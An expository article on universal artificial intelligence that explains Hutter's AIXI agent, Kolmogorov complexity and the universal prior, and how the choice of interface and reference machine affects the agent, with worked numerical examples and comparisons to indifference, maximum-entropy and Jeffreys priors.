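# Input and Output Spaces and Universal Prior Knowledge in General-Purpose Agents

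## How a general agent, its interface and its starting beliefs are defined

A general-purpose agent is a system meant to do well in many different settings, including ones its designers did not foresee. Universal artificial intelligence is a mathematical theory of such agents that, in its basic form, ignores how much computation they need. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed it from 2000 onwards by combining sequential decision theory with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, published in 1964. Sequential decision theory covers how to act when one knows how likely each response of the world is, and Solomonoff's theory supplies those probabilities when they are unknown. The result is an ideal agent named AIXI.

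An agent needs an interface and some initial beliefs before it can act. The interface is the fixed set of signals that the agent can receive and send. The designer of a chess program can fit both to the task, by providing one action for each legal move and building in chess knowledge, but the designer of a general agent cannot. Researchers disagree about how much the choice of interface and initial beliefs matters for a general agent. Their arguments rely on a few definitions and theorems, most of them short.

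### The loop between agent and environment

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Marcus Hutter, 2003) models the agent and its environment as two computers joined by a pair of tapes. In turn k, the agent writes an action aₖ on the first tape. The environment reads the action and writes a percept on the second tape, consisting of an observation oₖ and a numerical reward rₖ. The agent reads the percept, and turn k + 1 begins. Each computer also has a work tape that the other cannot read. The loop ends after m turns, the agent's lifetime.

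The output space is the set of possible actions, the input space is the set of possible percepts, and together they make up the interface. The history before turn k is the record a₁o₁r₁ … aₖ₋₁oₖ₋₁rₖ₋₁. A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every history. The true environment μ is a probability distribution over percepts, given the history and the latest action. The latest observation need not sum up all that matters about the past (the Markov property), and the environment's rules may change over time.

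The value of a policy π in an environment μ is the total reward it can expect there:

V(π, μ) = expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ

The agent's objective must sum rewards over its whole lifetime. Suppose the agent plays chess against its environment and receives a reward of 1 for each game it wins and 0 at every other turn. If it maximized only the next reward, it would have no basis for choosing between opening moves, because each gives a reward of 0.

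Apart from the reward, the agent and the environment are the same kind of object. Hutter breaks this symmetry for the practical reason that people will be part of the environment and want to specify what counts as good.

Finding the best policy is difficult in principle because the agent does not know μ. If it did, and if the spaces and the lifetime were finite, it could find the best policy by search. It would lay out every sequence of actions and percepts as a tree and work back from the end, averaging over percepts and picking the best action at each branching. In practice, this search would take far too long.

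### How wide the interface is meant to be

Hutter assumes that the input and output spaces are finite, that rewards are nonnegative and bounded, and that the agent looks ahead over a finite number of turns. Having finitely many actions guarantees that a best one exists, and having finitely many percepts and bounded rewards guarantees that the expected values exist. Hutter adds that many of the theorems hold without some of these assumptions.

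Finite does not mean small. The theory is meant for agents at least as complex as a human being, and Hutter's picture is of an agent that takes in images from a digital video camera and puts out images on a monitor. He attaches rough sizes to that picture, and Hutter, in *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, glosses each of them:

| Quantity | Intended size | Gloss |
|---|---|---|
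| Length of one turn's action and percept | 2^16 bits | The interface is wide |
| Turns played so far | 2^24 | The agent has explored the interface enough |
| Lifetime in turns | 2^32 | Death is far away |
| Possible pairs of action and percept | 2^65536 | Most of them never occur |

A word of 2^16 = 65,536 bits can hold one black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels. A lifetime of 2^32 turns lasts 136 years at one turn per second. A 65,536-bit word can take 2^65536 values, a number with 19,729 digits, so even a long-lived agent meets practically none of the possible pairs. Hutter never uses these sizes in a proof, and many of his examples use a single bit instead. He uses them to filter out theorems that don't interest him because they become empty at this scale.

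The agent therefore cannot learn by tabulating cases. The simplest methods of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error) keep a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action, and fill each cell with the average reward that followed. That average becomes reliable only after many visits to the cell. At Hutter's scale, almost every percept occurs at most once, so almost every cell stays empty.

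Even when a huge number of percepts is possible, the same one could keep recurring. A camera pointed at a dark wall could return the same picture four billion times. Hutter therefore also assumes that real percepts contain random detail in every turn, which makes exact repeats rare even in a dull environment, though the rules that generate the percepts may still be short. If the table has a row for every history instead of every percept, no row can come up twice, because a history only grows. Hutter also sees no obvious measure of similarity, valid for all environments, that an agent could use to merge similar rows. In this theory, the agent instead relies on its starting beliefs to apply what it learned from one picture to a different one.

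### Programs, complexity and the reference machine

The agent's starting beliefs depend on the length of computer programs. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that follows a finite list of instructions for reading and writing symbols on a tape, with no limit on time or memory. A universal Turing machine U can imitate every other one. Given a description i of some machine Tᵢ, followed by an input q, U prints what Tᵢ would have printed on q alone. Hutter gives the example of a personal computer (U) running an interpreter for the programming language Lisp (i) on a Lisp program (q). All programs are measured on one chosen universal machine, called the reference machine.

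The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine print x and halt:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p. Take a string of one million ones. A program for it needs a short loop and the number one million, and a standard way of writing that number takes about 29 bits, so K is 29 plus a modest constant for the loop. Now take a million coin flips. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, against 2^n strings of n bits. So fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, and the coin flips almost certainly need a program about as long as themselves.

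Programs on U mark their own end, so no valid program is the beginning of another. The sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all valid programs is therefore at most 1, which lets these numbers serve as probabilities. No algorithm computes K, because a short candidate program may run for a very long time and no general method can tell whether it will ever halt. A longer search can lower an estimate of K but cannot certify that the estimate equals K.

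K plainly depends on U. The invariance theorem limits how much. Let U′ be a second universal machine, and let p be the shortest program for x on U′. Write an interpreter for U′ that runs on U, and call it i. Then U, given i followed by p, prints x. So

K_U(x) ≤ K_U′(x) + ℓ(i)

The same argument with the machines swapped gives a bound in the other direction. The interpreter does not depend on x, so the two complexities differ by at most a constant that is the same for every x.

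The choice of machine matters less when the interpreter is short relative to the thing described. If the interpreter takes 20,000 bits, then for a video whose complexity is a billion bits, the choice of machine changes K by at most 0.002 per cent. For a string whose complexity is 100 bits, the change can be much larger than the complexity itself. Hutter therefore adds a "short compiler" assumption, which states that any two natural programming systems have short interpreters for each other. He suggests fewer than 100,000 bits, on one agreed machine, as a possible test of what counts as natural. He acknowledges that nobody can prove or refute the assumption, because "natural" has no rigorous definition.

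### The universal prior

Solomonoff turned program length into belief. Feed the reference machine with fair coin flips instead of a program someone wrote, and ask how likely its output is to begin with the string x. That probability is the universal prior M:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

A program p of length ℓ(p) has probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), since each random bit has a 1/2 chance of matching the corresponding bit of p. The program consists only of the bits U has read by the time it prints the last symbol of x.

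Hutter's slides give the example of a sequence that begins 1, 2, 3, 4. One rule that fits is that the i-th term is i, which makes the next number 5. Another is i⁴ − 10i³ + 35i² − 49i + 24, which also fits the first four terms exactly but makes the next number 29. M includes both rules, but if the second takes 30 more bits to write down, it starts with about a billionth of the weight of the first. The first four terms don't change that ratio, because both rules fit them. A fifth term of 29 would rule out the simple rule and shift its share of the probability to the complicated one. The predicted probability that y follows x is M(xy)/M(x).

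The probabilities that M assigns to the possible next symbols add up to slightly less than 1, because some programs print x and then stop, or run forever without printing anything more. Mathematicians call such a function a semimeasure. Where the difference matters, one can rescale M so that the probabilities add up to 1.

There is a second way to write the same idea, and agents need it. Take every computable distribution ν, or more exactly every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below, and average them with weights 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. The average agrees with M up to a constant factor. For an agent, each ν is an environment, and the percepts depend on the actions taken:

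ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(percepts | actions), summed over all such ν

M denotes the prior used for prediction alone, and ξ denotes its counterpart for an agent that also acts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which builds on Hutter's theory for settings with several agents, defines the mixture with weights of this kind.

### Why the predictions become accurate

The strength of M comes from one inequality. For every computable distribution μ, and up to a constant factor,

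M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x)

This property, called dominance, means that M gives every string at least μ's probability for that string times a factor fixed by the complexity of μ. To prove this, we use a Turing machine T that turns fair coin flips into strings distributed according to μ and whose description has length K(μ), up to an additive constant. The sum that defines M includes all programs that consist of this description followed by an input for T. Their terms share the factor 2^(−K(μ)), up to a multiplicative constant, and the remaining factors add up to μ(x). Omitting all other programs can only lower the sum, so the product of these two quantities is a lower bound on M(x).

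The bound on errors follows in three steps. Measure the loss of a predictor on x by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to x. By dominance, the extra loss of M compared with μ is

ln μ(x) − ln M(x) ≤ K(μ) · ln 2

plus a constant, for strings of any length. Next, write the probability of the whole string as a product of the probabilities of its successive bits, so that the total extra loss becomes a sum with one term for each prediction. Last, average over strings drawn from μ. Each term then equals a standard measure of the distance between two distributions (the relative entropy), and that is at least twice the squared difference between the probabilities that M and μ give to the next bit. So the expected squared differences, added up over an endless sequence, come to at most ½ K(μ) ln 2. A sum of infinitely many terms can stay finite only if the terms shrink towards zero.

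For an environment whose rules fit in 100 bits, the total extra loss is at most 100 × 0.693, or about 69, ignoring constants, and the squared differences add up to at most about 35. The expected number of predictions in which M differs from the true probability by more than 0.1 is therefore at most 35 / 0.1², or about 3,500, over all time. A single percept at Hutter's scale contains more bits than that. If the environment is also deterministic, a predictor that always bets on the likelier bit errs only when M gave the right bit a probability of one half or less. Each such error adds at least ln 2 to the loss, so the predictor makes at most about 100 errors over all time.

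Hutter also gives a bound for noisy environments. If a predictor that knows μ has an expected loss of L, the universal predictor's expected loss is at most 2 ln 2 · K(μ) + 2√(L · ln 2 · K(μ)) higher. For the same 100-bit environment, if the informed predictor makes 10,000 errors, the bound is about 1,800 additional errors.

These bounds assume that μ is computable, and they do not specify when the errors will occur. They also do not guarantee that M is the best predictor for a particular sequence. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that a machine that predicts only zeros beats M on a string of zeros, though that machine's complexity on U limits its advantage. The constants left aside above come from the reference machine, and for a 100-bit environment they may well be larger than 100.

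### AIXI

AIXI puts the universal prior in the place of the unknown μ in the search tree described earlier. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives it in one line. With the variable that each operation ranges over in square brackets, the action in turn k is

aₖ = argmax[aₖ] Σ[oₖrₖ] … max[aₘ] Σ[oₘrₘ] (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ[q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ] 2^(−ℓ(q))

It reads most easily from the right.

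- The letter q stands for a candidate environment, written as a program for the reference machine. The condition under the last sum keeps a program only if, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, it prints exactly the percepts o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. The percepts before turn k are the ones that really arrived, so a program that gets the past wrong drops out.
- Each surviving program counts with weight 2^(−ℓ(q)). The sum of these weights is the agent's belief in that whole course of events.
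- The bracket rₖ + … + rₘ is the reward that the agent would collect from now until the end of its life.
- The sum over oₘrₘ averages over what the environment might return in the last turn, and the max over aₘ picks the best last action.
- The dots repeat that pair for every turn back to the present one. The order matters, because the agent will have seen each percept before it must choose the action that follows.
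- The argmax at the front returns the action whose total comes out highest.

All the programs q are deterministic. The formula still covers chance, because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones.

A small example shows how the formula leads an agent to explore without a separate rule for exploration. Suppose only two programs are consistent with the history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter has four times the weight, so the agent assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Button A gives a reward of 1 under both programs. Button B gives 0 under the shorter program and 3 under the longer. With one turn left, the expected reward is 1 for A and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for B, so the agent presses A. With three turns left, pressing A every time yields 3. Pressing B first reveals which program is true. If it is the longer one, the agent keeps pressing B and collects 9 in total.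 Otherwise, it switches to A and collects 2. The expected total is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4, so the agent presses B first.

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward when environments are weighted by the universal prior, although other agents can earn more in some environments. Hutter also proves that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

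Neither result guarantees good performance in the agent's actual environment. The bound on prediction errors does not fill this gap, because a wrong prediction loses only one round, while an agent that takes a wrong action may never see the alternative. Hutter's slides give two counterexamples. In the first, the opening action decides whether every later reward is 1 or 0, and the agent cannot find out beforehand which action is which, so no agent can do well in both versions of the environment. In the second, one action out of a large set earns a reward and all the others earn nothing. If actions are 1,000 bits long and the right one has no short description, the environment has a complexity of only about 1,000 bits, yet the agent may need on the order of 2^1000 attempts. The large output space is harmless in this example only if the input contains information about the right action. Once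 the history contains enough of that information, in any form, what remains to be found can be small.

AIXI also cannot run on any computer. The formula sums over infinitely many programs, and no general method can tell which of them will ever produce the required output. Hutter describes the agent's actions as limit-computable, meaning that a machine can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action but cannot determine when it has settled. His reduced version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps. Its computing time is on the order of t · 2^l, which is about 10^30 times t when l = 100.

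Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". Solomonoff had earlier used "gold standard" to describe his prior. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) asks whether his definition can give real guidance when nobody can compute it. The paper attributes good prediction to dominance, the property from which the error bound follows, and a great many different priors have that property.

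### The two choices that remain

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a "nearly parameter-free" description of general intelligence. Three parameters remain. One is the lifetime m, or more generally how far ahead the agent looks. In his 2003 paper, Hutter considers this the only nontrivial dependence, but it concerns the agent's patience and has little to do with its interface or beliefs.

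Hutter grants that his formula depends on the interface, meaning the input and output spaces, and on the reference machine U. He expects the spaces to introduce no bias if they are simple enough, such as all strings of length 2^16. He says that changing U affects the formula only slightly, because program lengths shift by at most a constant. By 2012 he was content to let the designer choose any finite spaces and any reasonable U.

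However, a constant difference in program length can greatly change an agent's starting beliefs. If an interpreter takes c bits, changing the machine can multiply or divide an environment's starting weight by up to 2^c, which is about 10^30 when c = 100. A predictor recovers from a bad start after a bounded number of errors, but an agent is not guaranteed to recover. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that under some universal priors AIXI never comes to act optimally.

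## The view that any large enough interface will do

Hutter makes his case for a general-purpose interface in a short remark that he has repeated, with small changes, since 2000. In most of his examples he tailors the interface to the problem, with one bit per turn for predicting a binary sequence and a set of moves for a board game. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, his first long paper on AIXI, he adds that this tailoring is unnecessary in principle. He says large enough spaces "serve every need" because the agent can convert their symbols into whatever form it needs. His example is 2^32 bits, about half a gigabyte per turn.

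Later that year, Hutter (2000) asked for spaces that are both large and simple in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*. He wrote that the natural numbers would be ideal, except that an agent with infinitely many actions may have no best one. In his lecture slides, he adds that in theory even the smallest interface will do, since one can send any symbol as a series of bits.

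The remark has always come with the qualification that an agent learning tic-tac-toe through a camera and a monitor must also learn to see and to draw. Hutter takes the same view of chess. The input can be one photograph per move, and the output can be the motions of a robot arm, which might pick up the wrong piece or knock several over. He suggests counting every illegal move as a lost game and leaving the rest to the agent. The agent must then translate between pictures and positions itself, and Hutter's claim depends on how much extra learning that takes.

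### Why a change of format costs a fixed number of bits

Let f be a computable function that turns strings in one format into strings in another. A program that prints x, joined to a program for f, prints f(x). So, up to a constant for joining the two,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f)

If f is also one-to-one and onto, a program can invert it by computing f(s) for each string s in turn until the result matches the string to be decoded. This program is hardly longer than one for f, so K(x) is at most K(f(x)) + K(f), again up to a constant. Changing the format therefore shifts the complexity of the data by at most about K(f) in either direction, however long the data are.

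The same construction works for environments. Place a translator between the agent and an environment μ. It converts each action into the old format with a program g, passes it to μ, and converts the percept that comes back with a program f. From the agent's side, μ and the translator form a single new environment μ′, with

K(μ′) ≤ K(μ) + K(f) + K(g)

Hutter proves that, for percepts from an alphabet of any finite size, the expected squared differences between predicted and true probabilities add up to at most K(μ) · ln 2, ignoring constants. This bound depends on the environment only through its complexity, K(μ), so the size of the alphabet does not appear in it. For single bits it agrees with the earlier figure of ½ K(μ) ln 2, which counts the squared difference for only one of the two possible symbols. The translator raises the bound by about 0.69 for each bit of its length, and this increase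 is the same however many turns the agent plays.

*Law without law* (2017), which tries to derive features of physics from algorithmic probability, reaches a similar result in a different way. It proves that recoding the data amounts to changing the reference machine. If U is a universal machine and φ is a recoding, then a machine V that runs U and applies the inverse of φ to U's output is also universal. V can imitate any machine T by running the program with which U imitates "T followed by φ", because the inverse of φ then cancels φ. An agent that uses U and receives recoded data therefore assigns the same probabilities as an agent that uses V and receives the original data. The paper's simplest example of a recoding swaps 0s and 1s. The theorem requires that the recoding and its inverse be computable, and that the bits keep the order in which they arrive.

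Because of this equivalence, the invariance theorem limits the effect of the choice of encoding just as much as it limits the effect of the choice of machine. If a badly chosen machine can ruin an agent, so can a badly chosen encoding. The theorem also leaves the encoding to be chosen. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that K applies to strings, so to measure anything else, one must first fix a way of writing it as a string.

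The universal prior also depends little on how the hypotheses are labeled. Suppose θ is the chance that a coin lands heads. A uniform prior over θ gives a probability of 1/2 to the event that θ is below 1/2. A uniform prior over θ² gives the same event a probability of 1/4, because θ is below 1/2 exactly when θ² is below 1/4. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) argues that the universal prior avoids this conflict. A short formula converts θ into θ² and back, so the two numbers have nearly the same complexity, and their weights agree up to a constant factor.

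### Tic-tac-toe through a camera

Some invented but plausible sizes show what the camera adds. A tic-tac-toe board has nine cells, each empty or marked with a cross or a nought, so there are 3^9 = 19,683 arrangements, and 15 bits are enough to number them. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels takes 65,536 bits. Suppose the rules and a fixed opponent fit into a program of 1,000 bits, and a program for drawing the board takes another 3,000. The camera then multiplies the length of percepts by more than 4,000, but the complexity of the environment by at most four.

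In this theory, AIXI learns to see by finding the program that draws the pictures, so it does not need a separate program for recognizing them. Its prior already includes the 4,000-bit program that plays the game and draws the result. Once the pictures have ruled out the simpler programs, that program dominates the agent's predictions, and the agent's knowledge of the position is implicit in the program's internal state.

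If the opponent is deterministic, a predictor that always predicts the most likely picture is wrong at most about 4,000 times, compared with 1,000 for the 15-bit codes. The actual number of errors may be far lower, because a wide percept also carries more information. The limit applies to the total loss in bits, which is at most the complexity of the environment. If the agent gives the first picture a probability of 2^(−2500), that picture alone accounts for 2,500 of the 4,000 bits.

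A real room is harder to describe than a clean drawing because it has shadows, a tilted table and hands that cover the board. Suppose the translator needs 100,000 bits to handle these. The bound then allows about 7 million turns in which some probability is off by more than 0.1, or about 80 days at one turn per second. That is a tiny part of the 136-year lifetime that Hutter has in mind, but a long time for someone who only wants a tic-tac-toe player.

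Camera noise raises a different worry because it makes every picture hard to compress. Hutter responds by separating the complexity of the data from the complexity of the environment. Suppose each pixel has a 1 in 100 chance of flipping. Describing which pixels flipped takes about 5,300 bits per picture, so after 1,000 turns the data contain about 5.3 million bits of noise. But the environment's program needs only one more instruction, to flip pixels at that rate, which may take 100 bits.

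| | Board codes | Clean camera | Noisy camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of one observation (bits) | 15 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| Complexity added to the data per turn (bits) | under 4 | under 4 | about 5,300 |
| Complexity of the environment (bits) | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,100 |
| Bound on the summed squared differences | 693 | 2,773 | 2,842 |

The prediction bound tracks the third row and barely changes with the second. Noise still raises Hutter's bound on extra losses, because that bound grows with the losses of a predictor that knows μ, and noise increases those losses. For an environment of 4,100 bits, the universal predictor's extra loss is at most about 5,700 if the predictor that knows μ never errs, and about 16,300 if it errs 10,000 times.

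### Encrypted inputs and limited computation

Ciphers are a severe test of the claim because people design them to make data look patternless. Hutter considers RSA, which encrypts messages with a public number n, the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can decrypt quickly. The encryption program is short, and so is a program that decrypts from n alone by trying out divisors until it finds the primes. That search may take impractically long, but it adds almost nothing to the program's length, so AIXI needs only slightly more experience with encrypted inputs than with plain ones. In the slides, Hutter calls AIXI "immune to encryption" and concludes that in general it does not matter how one presents information to it.

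The same reasoning applies to ciphers with a secret key. A random 256-bit key adds 256 bits to the complexity of the environment and about 177 to the prediction bound. Trying every key would take about 10^77 attempts, but AIXI can do this because the theory does not limit computation. Only a random key as long as all the messages combined would defeat AIXI, because every message would then be compatible with every encrypted text.

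AIXItl, the version with limited computation, lacks this immunity. It is guaranteed to do as well as the best agent whose program has at most l bits and runs for at most t steps per turn, provided that a proof of limited length shows that the program's rating of its own performance is never too high. If no program within those limits can decrypt the inputs, the guarantee is of little use. Hutter notes that AIXItl could in theory factor n during its setup phase, before the first turn, but no practical setup time would suffice. Some encrypted inputs are easier to handle. If someone encrypts tic-tac-toe boards with the simplest form of RSA, an agent that knows n can encrypt all 19,683 boards in advance and look up each message as it arrives.

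An ordinary camera causes a milder form of the same trouble. Hutter gives the time that a brute-force version of his agent needs for each turn as being on the order of

(|X| · |Y|)^h · 2^l · t

where |X| and |Y| are the numbers of possible percepts and actions and h is the number of turns it looks ahead. With 19,683 boards, nine moves and five turns, the first factor is about 1.7 × 10^26. If both input and output are images of 65,536 bits, it is a number with nearly 200,000 digits.

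AIXItl avoids this factor because it compares whole policies instead of searching the tree of actions and percepts. Its time per turn is on the order of 2^l · t. The interface still affects l, because a policy that plays from pictures has to contain the code for reading them. If that code takes 3,000 bits, l rises by 3,000. This adds only a modest, fixed amount to the experience the agent needs, but it multiplies the computing time by 2^3000, or about 10^903.

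Hutter accepts this. He considers the separation of learning speed from computing time one of the key insights behind his theory, and he does not apply his remark about interfaces to practical systems. For those, he recommends using special-purpose algorithms from the start, many of them to simplify the input and output, as in vision, language and robotics. A programmer who crops the photograph to the board and converts it into nine symbols is following his advice.

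### Interfaces that lose information

The argument also assumes that the translation preserves whatever the agent needs to know, which size alone does not ensure. An interface is adequate if the agent can work out what it needs from the whole history, even when a single percept is not enough. Suppose the camera is so blurred that it shows which cells are full but not who filled them. The agent has a record of its own moves, so it can infer that the remaining marks are the opponent's. But if the camera shows only the number of marks on the board, many different replies by the opponent produce the same picture, and the agent may never learn where the opponent played.

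*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) examines recodings that merge cases. For example, squaring a number between −1 and 1 gives θ and −θ the same label. A uniform prior is inconsistent under such recodings, but the universal prior stays approximately consistent because it gives the merged label about as much weight as the separate labels had together. An agent using the universal prior therefore has coherent beliefs about the merged cases, but it still cannot tell θ from −θ.

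A recoding can also keep all the information and hide the pattern. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* studies how to separate the regular part of a string from its random part by finding the smallest set containing the string that a description of a given length can specify. Reshuffling all strings with a computable one-to-one rule leaves this analysis essentially intact. Replacing each string with its shortest program destroys it, because a shortest program cannot be compressed further and so looks like noise. Hutter's argument does not cover this recoding, because no algorithm computes it and it is not onto, since some strings are not the shortest program for anything. The paper attributes the damage to the recoding not being onto.

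### Large output spaces

Hutter's earlier example of a single rewarded action with no short description suggests that the case for wide outputs is weaker than the case for wide inputs. Let N be the number of actions that could be the right one, which is about |Y|. An agent can test at most N − 1 of them in its first N − 1 turns, so if the right action is among those left untested, the agent fails on every one of those turns. The worst-case number of failures is therefore about |Y|, which here is also about 2^K(μ). This holds for any agent whose designer did not know the right action, so Hutter does not count it as a defect of AIXI.

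If actions are 20 bits long, trying them all at one per second takes 12 days. With 30 bits it takes 34 years, while the bound on the summed squared differences rises only from about 14 to about 21. Prediction is easy in this environment because an agent that expects a reward of 0 is right every time until it finds the action. The prediction bound holds for agents, but Hutter notes that it covers only the history that occurs. It gives no guarantee about what would have followed the actions the agent did not take.

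A predictor of bits learns more from a mistake than an agent does from a failed action. When the predictor guesses wrong, it learns the right bit and discards the programs that predicted the wrong one, which held at least half of the remaining weight. A failed action eliminates only one candidate. Even for an AIXI agent that earns a reward for each correct guess in a binary sequence, Hutter could prove only that the number of errors is at most on the order of 2^K, where K is the complexity of the sequence. He strongly suspects that the true figure is closer to K. Splitting a long action into single bits does not by itself help the agent find the rewarded action, because the environment still rewards only the complete string.

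The difficulty of drawing a move on a monitor depends on how the program reads the drawing. Suppose it picks the cell with the most black pixels. The output space has 2^65536 images, but almost all of them count as one of nine opening moves, so an agent that draws at random will hit any particular cell after about nine attempts on average. If the program instead accepts only nine exact images and treats every other image as a lost game, blind trial and error would practically never find a legal move.

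In the strict version, the agent's best chance of finding the right action comes from its camera. The pictures show the opponent's marks, and it takes few bits to state the guess that the environment accepts the kind of marks it displays. Hutter makes the general point with conditional complexity, K(μ | history), which is the length of the shortest program for μ that may consult the history. A limit of 2^K(μ) on the number of failures shrinks to about 2^K(μ | history) for the turns after that history. If the pictures determine all but three bits of the right action, the agent has eight candidates left to try.

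## The view that the universal prior is the least biased start

Hutter claims more for AIXI's starting beliefs than for its interface. In the abstract of his 2003 paper, he says he has strong arguments that AIXI is the "most intelligent unbiased agent possible". If he is right, no starting point is better than the universal prior when the designer knows nothing about the agent's future environment.

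Hutter uses "unbiased" narrowly, to mean that an agent's design does not depend on the true environment μ. AIXI meets this condition because its formula gives every computable environment ν a positive weight that depends only on the complexity K(ν). These weights still strongly favor simple environments. Hutter thinks an agent needs some preference to learn at all, and that only a preference for simplicity is general enough to apply everywhere. He also makes the stronger claim that no other agent learns significantly faster, which he expects to be true but does not prove.

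### Epicurus and Occam

The universal prior combines two old rules about explanations. The Greek philosopher Epicurus taught that one should keep every theory that is consistent with the observations. One of his followers gave the example of a dead body seen from far away. The observer has to accept poison, disease and an attack as possible causes until he can look more closely. Occam's razor, named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, is usually understood as the advice to keep only the simplest consistent theory.

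*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives the example of a watch that shows one o'clock. The watch may be right, it may be three o'clock and the watch two hours slow, or it may be ten in the morning and a friend has set the watch forward as a joke. An owner who believes every consistent explanation equally can't use the watch to tell the time, while one who accepts only the simplest has no reason to check a second clock before catching a train. Giving each hypothesis ν a weight of 2^(−K(ν)) avoids both problems. Every computable hypothesis keeps a positive weight, as Epicurus wanted, and each additional bit of complexity halves that weight, in the spirit of Occam.

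There are infinitely many computable environments, so equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Any prior that includes them all must therefore give most of them very little weight. But this doesn't determine which environments should get little weight, so ranking them by program length needs its own argument.

The *Treatise* derives the ranking from indifference among programs, which is the coin-flip definition of M in another form. Of all 30-bit strings, 2^20 begin with a given 10-bit program and only 2^18 with a given 12-bit one. The shorter program therefore gets four times the weight, without any assumption that simpler programs are more likely. The *Treatise* calls this a fundamental justification for Occam's razor. The argument's weak point is its choice to be indifferent among programs rather than outputs. If all outputs were treated as equally likely, every continuation of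 the past would be equally likely and the agent could never learn. The list of programs also depends on the choice of reference machine.

Keeping every hypothesis also helps with theories that people think of only after the data are known. A Bayesian is supposed to fix the list of hypotheses and their weights before seeing the data. But astronomers knew about the drift of Mercury's orbit long before general relativity explained it, so it is unclear what starting weight they should have given the new theory, or whether the old observations could count in its favor. Under the universal prior, a theory H has the weight 2^(−K(H)) whether or not anyone has thought of it, and old data count as much as new. A theory that fits the data by copying them into its text is at least as complex as the data, so its weight is tiny if the data are complex.

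### Indifference, maximum entropy and Jeffreys' prior

Statisticians have other rules for neutral starting beliefs. The oldest is the principle of indifference, which gives all hypotheses equal probability when there is no reason to favor any of them. If a bent coin lands heads with a chance of either 1/3 or 2/3, each possibility gets a probability of one half. Relabeling the hypotheses on a finite list doesn't change their probabilities. For an unknown quantity on a continuous scale, the rule becomes a uniform density, such as one between 0 and 1 for the share θ of black balls in an urn.

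A uniform density does not stay uniform when the scale changes, as the earlier example of θ and θ² showed. If φ = √θ, a small step dφ covers a range of 2φ dφ on the θ scale, so a density of 1 over θ becomes a density of 2φ over φ. Someone who is indifferent about θ gives a probability of 1/4 to θ being below 1/4, while someone who is indifferent about φ gives it 1/2. The first person also gives a probability of 1/2 to the first ball being black, while the second gives it 1/3.

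Counting raises the same problem. Suppose someone draws 1,000 balls, putting each one back. Treating every possible number of black balls, from 0 to 1,000, as equally likely gives each number a probability of about 0.1 per cent. Treating every possible sequence of colors as equally likely gives 500 black balls a probability of 2.5 per cent and 1,000 black balls a probability of about 10^−301.

The predictions from a uniform θ and a uniform φ converge quickly as data arrive. After n black balls in a row, the probability that the next is black is (n + 1)/(n + 2) for a uniform θ and (2n + 1)/(2n + 3) for a uniform φ. When n is 100, these are 99.020 and 99.015 per cent. So the dependence on scale mostly harms predictions from small amounts of data, where the universal prior is also weakest.

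The principle of maximum entropy extends indifference to cases where some facts are known. It selects the distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, among those that agree with the facts. If all one knows about a die is that its average roll is 4.5 instead of 3.5, the principle gives a six a probability of about 35 per cent and a one about 5 per cent. With no known facts and a bounded scale, it gives the uniform density, so it has the same problem with √θ as indifference. An agent at the start of its life has no such facts. Hutter says that indifference and maximum entropy often work in statistical physics but that neither covers every situation. He mentions maximum entropy only briefly and gives no example in which it fails.

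The statistician Harold Jeffreys solved the scaling problem in 1946. His approach is to look for changes that leave the problem essentially the same and to demand a prior that those changes leave alone. For the urn, his rule gives the density

1 / (π √(θ(1 − θ)))

which is higher near 0 and 1 than in the middle. Applying the rule directly to φ gives 2 / (π √(1 − φ²)), and converting the first density to the φ scale gives the same formula. Either way, the event that θ is below 1/4 has a probability of exactly 1/3.

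Jeffreys' rule also has limits. Some problems have no obvious symmetry. For a quantity that can be any real number, the symmetric choice is a flat density over the whole real line, which is not a probability distribution because its total is infinite. In problems with several unknowns, the result can depend on which ones are treated as secondary. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, grants that such rules often give good priors for small problems, but objects that they typically fail for very large classes of hypotheses. A general agent needs the largest class possible.

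### Splitting "non-black"

A second test is whether a prior stays consistent when one sorts the observations more or less finely. Suppose one observer of ravens records only whether each bird is black, and another records whether it is black, white or colored. Both care only about blackness, and both start indifferent.

The second observer spreads belief evenly over all ways of dividing the population into black, white and colored shares. More of these divisions have few black ravens than many, because a large non-black share can be split between white and colored in more ways. The density for the black share θ is therefore 2(1 − θ) instead of 1. The probability that the first raven is black drops from 1/2 to 1/3, and the probability that more than 90 per cent of ravens are black from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

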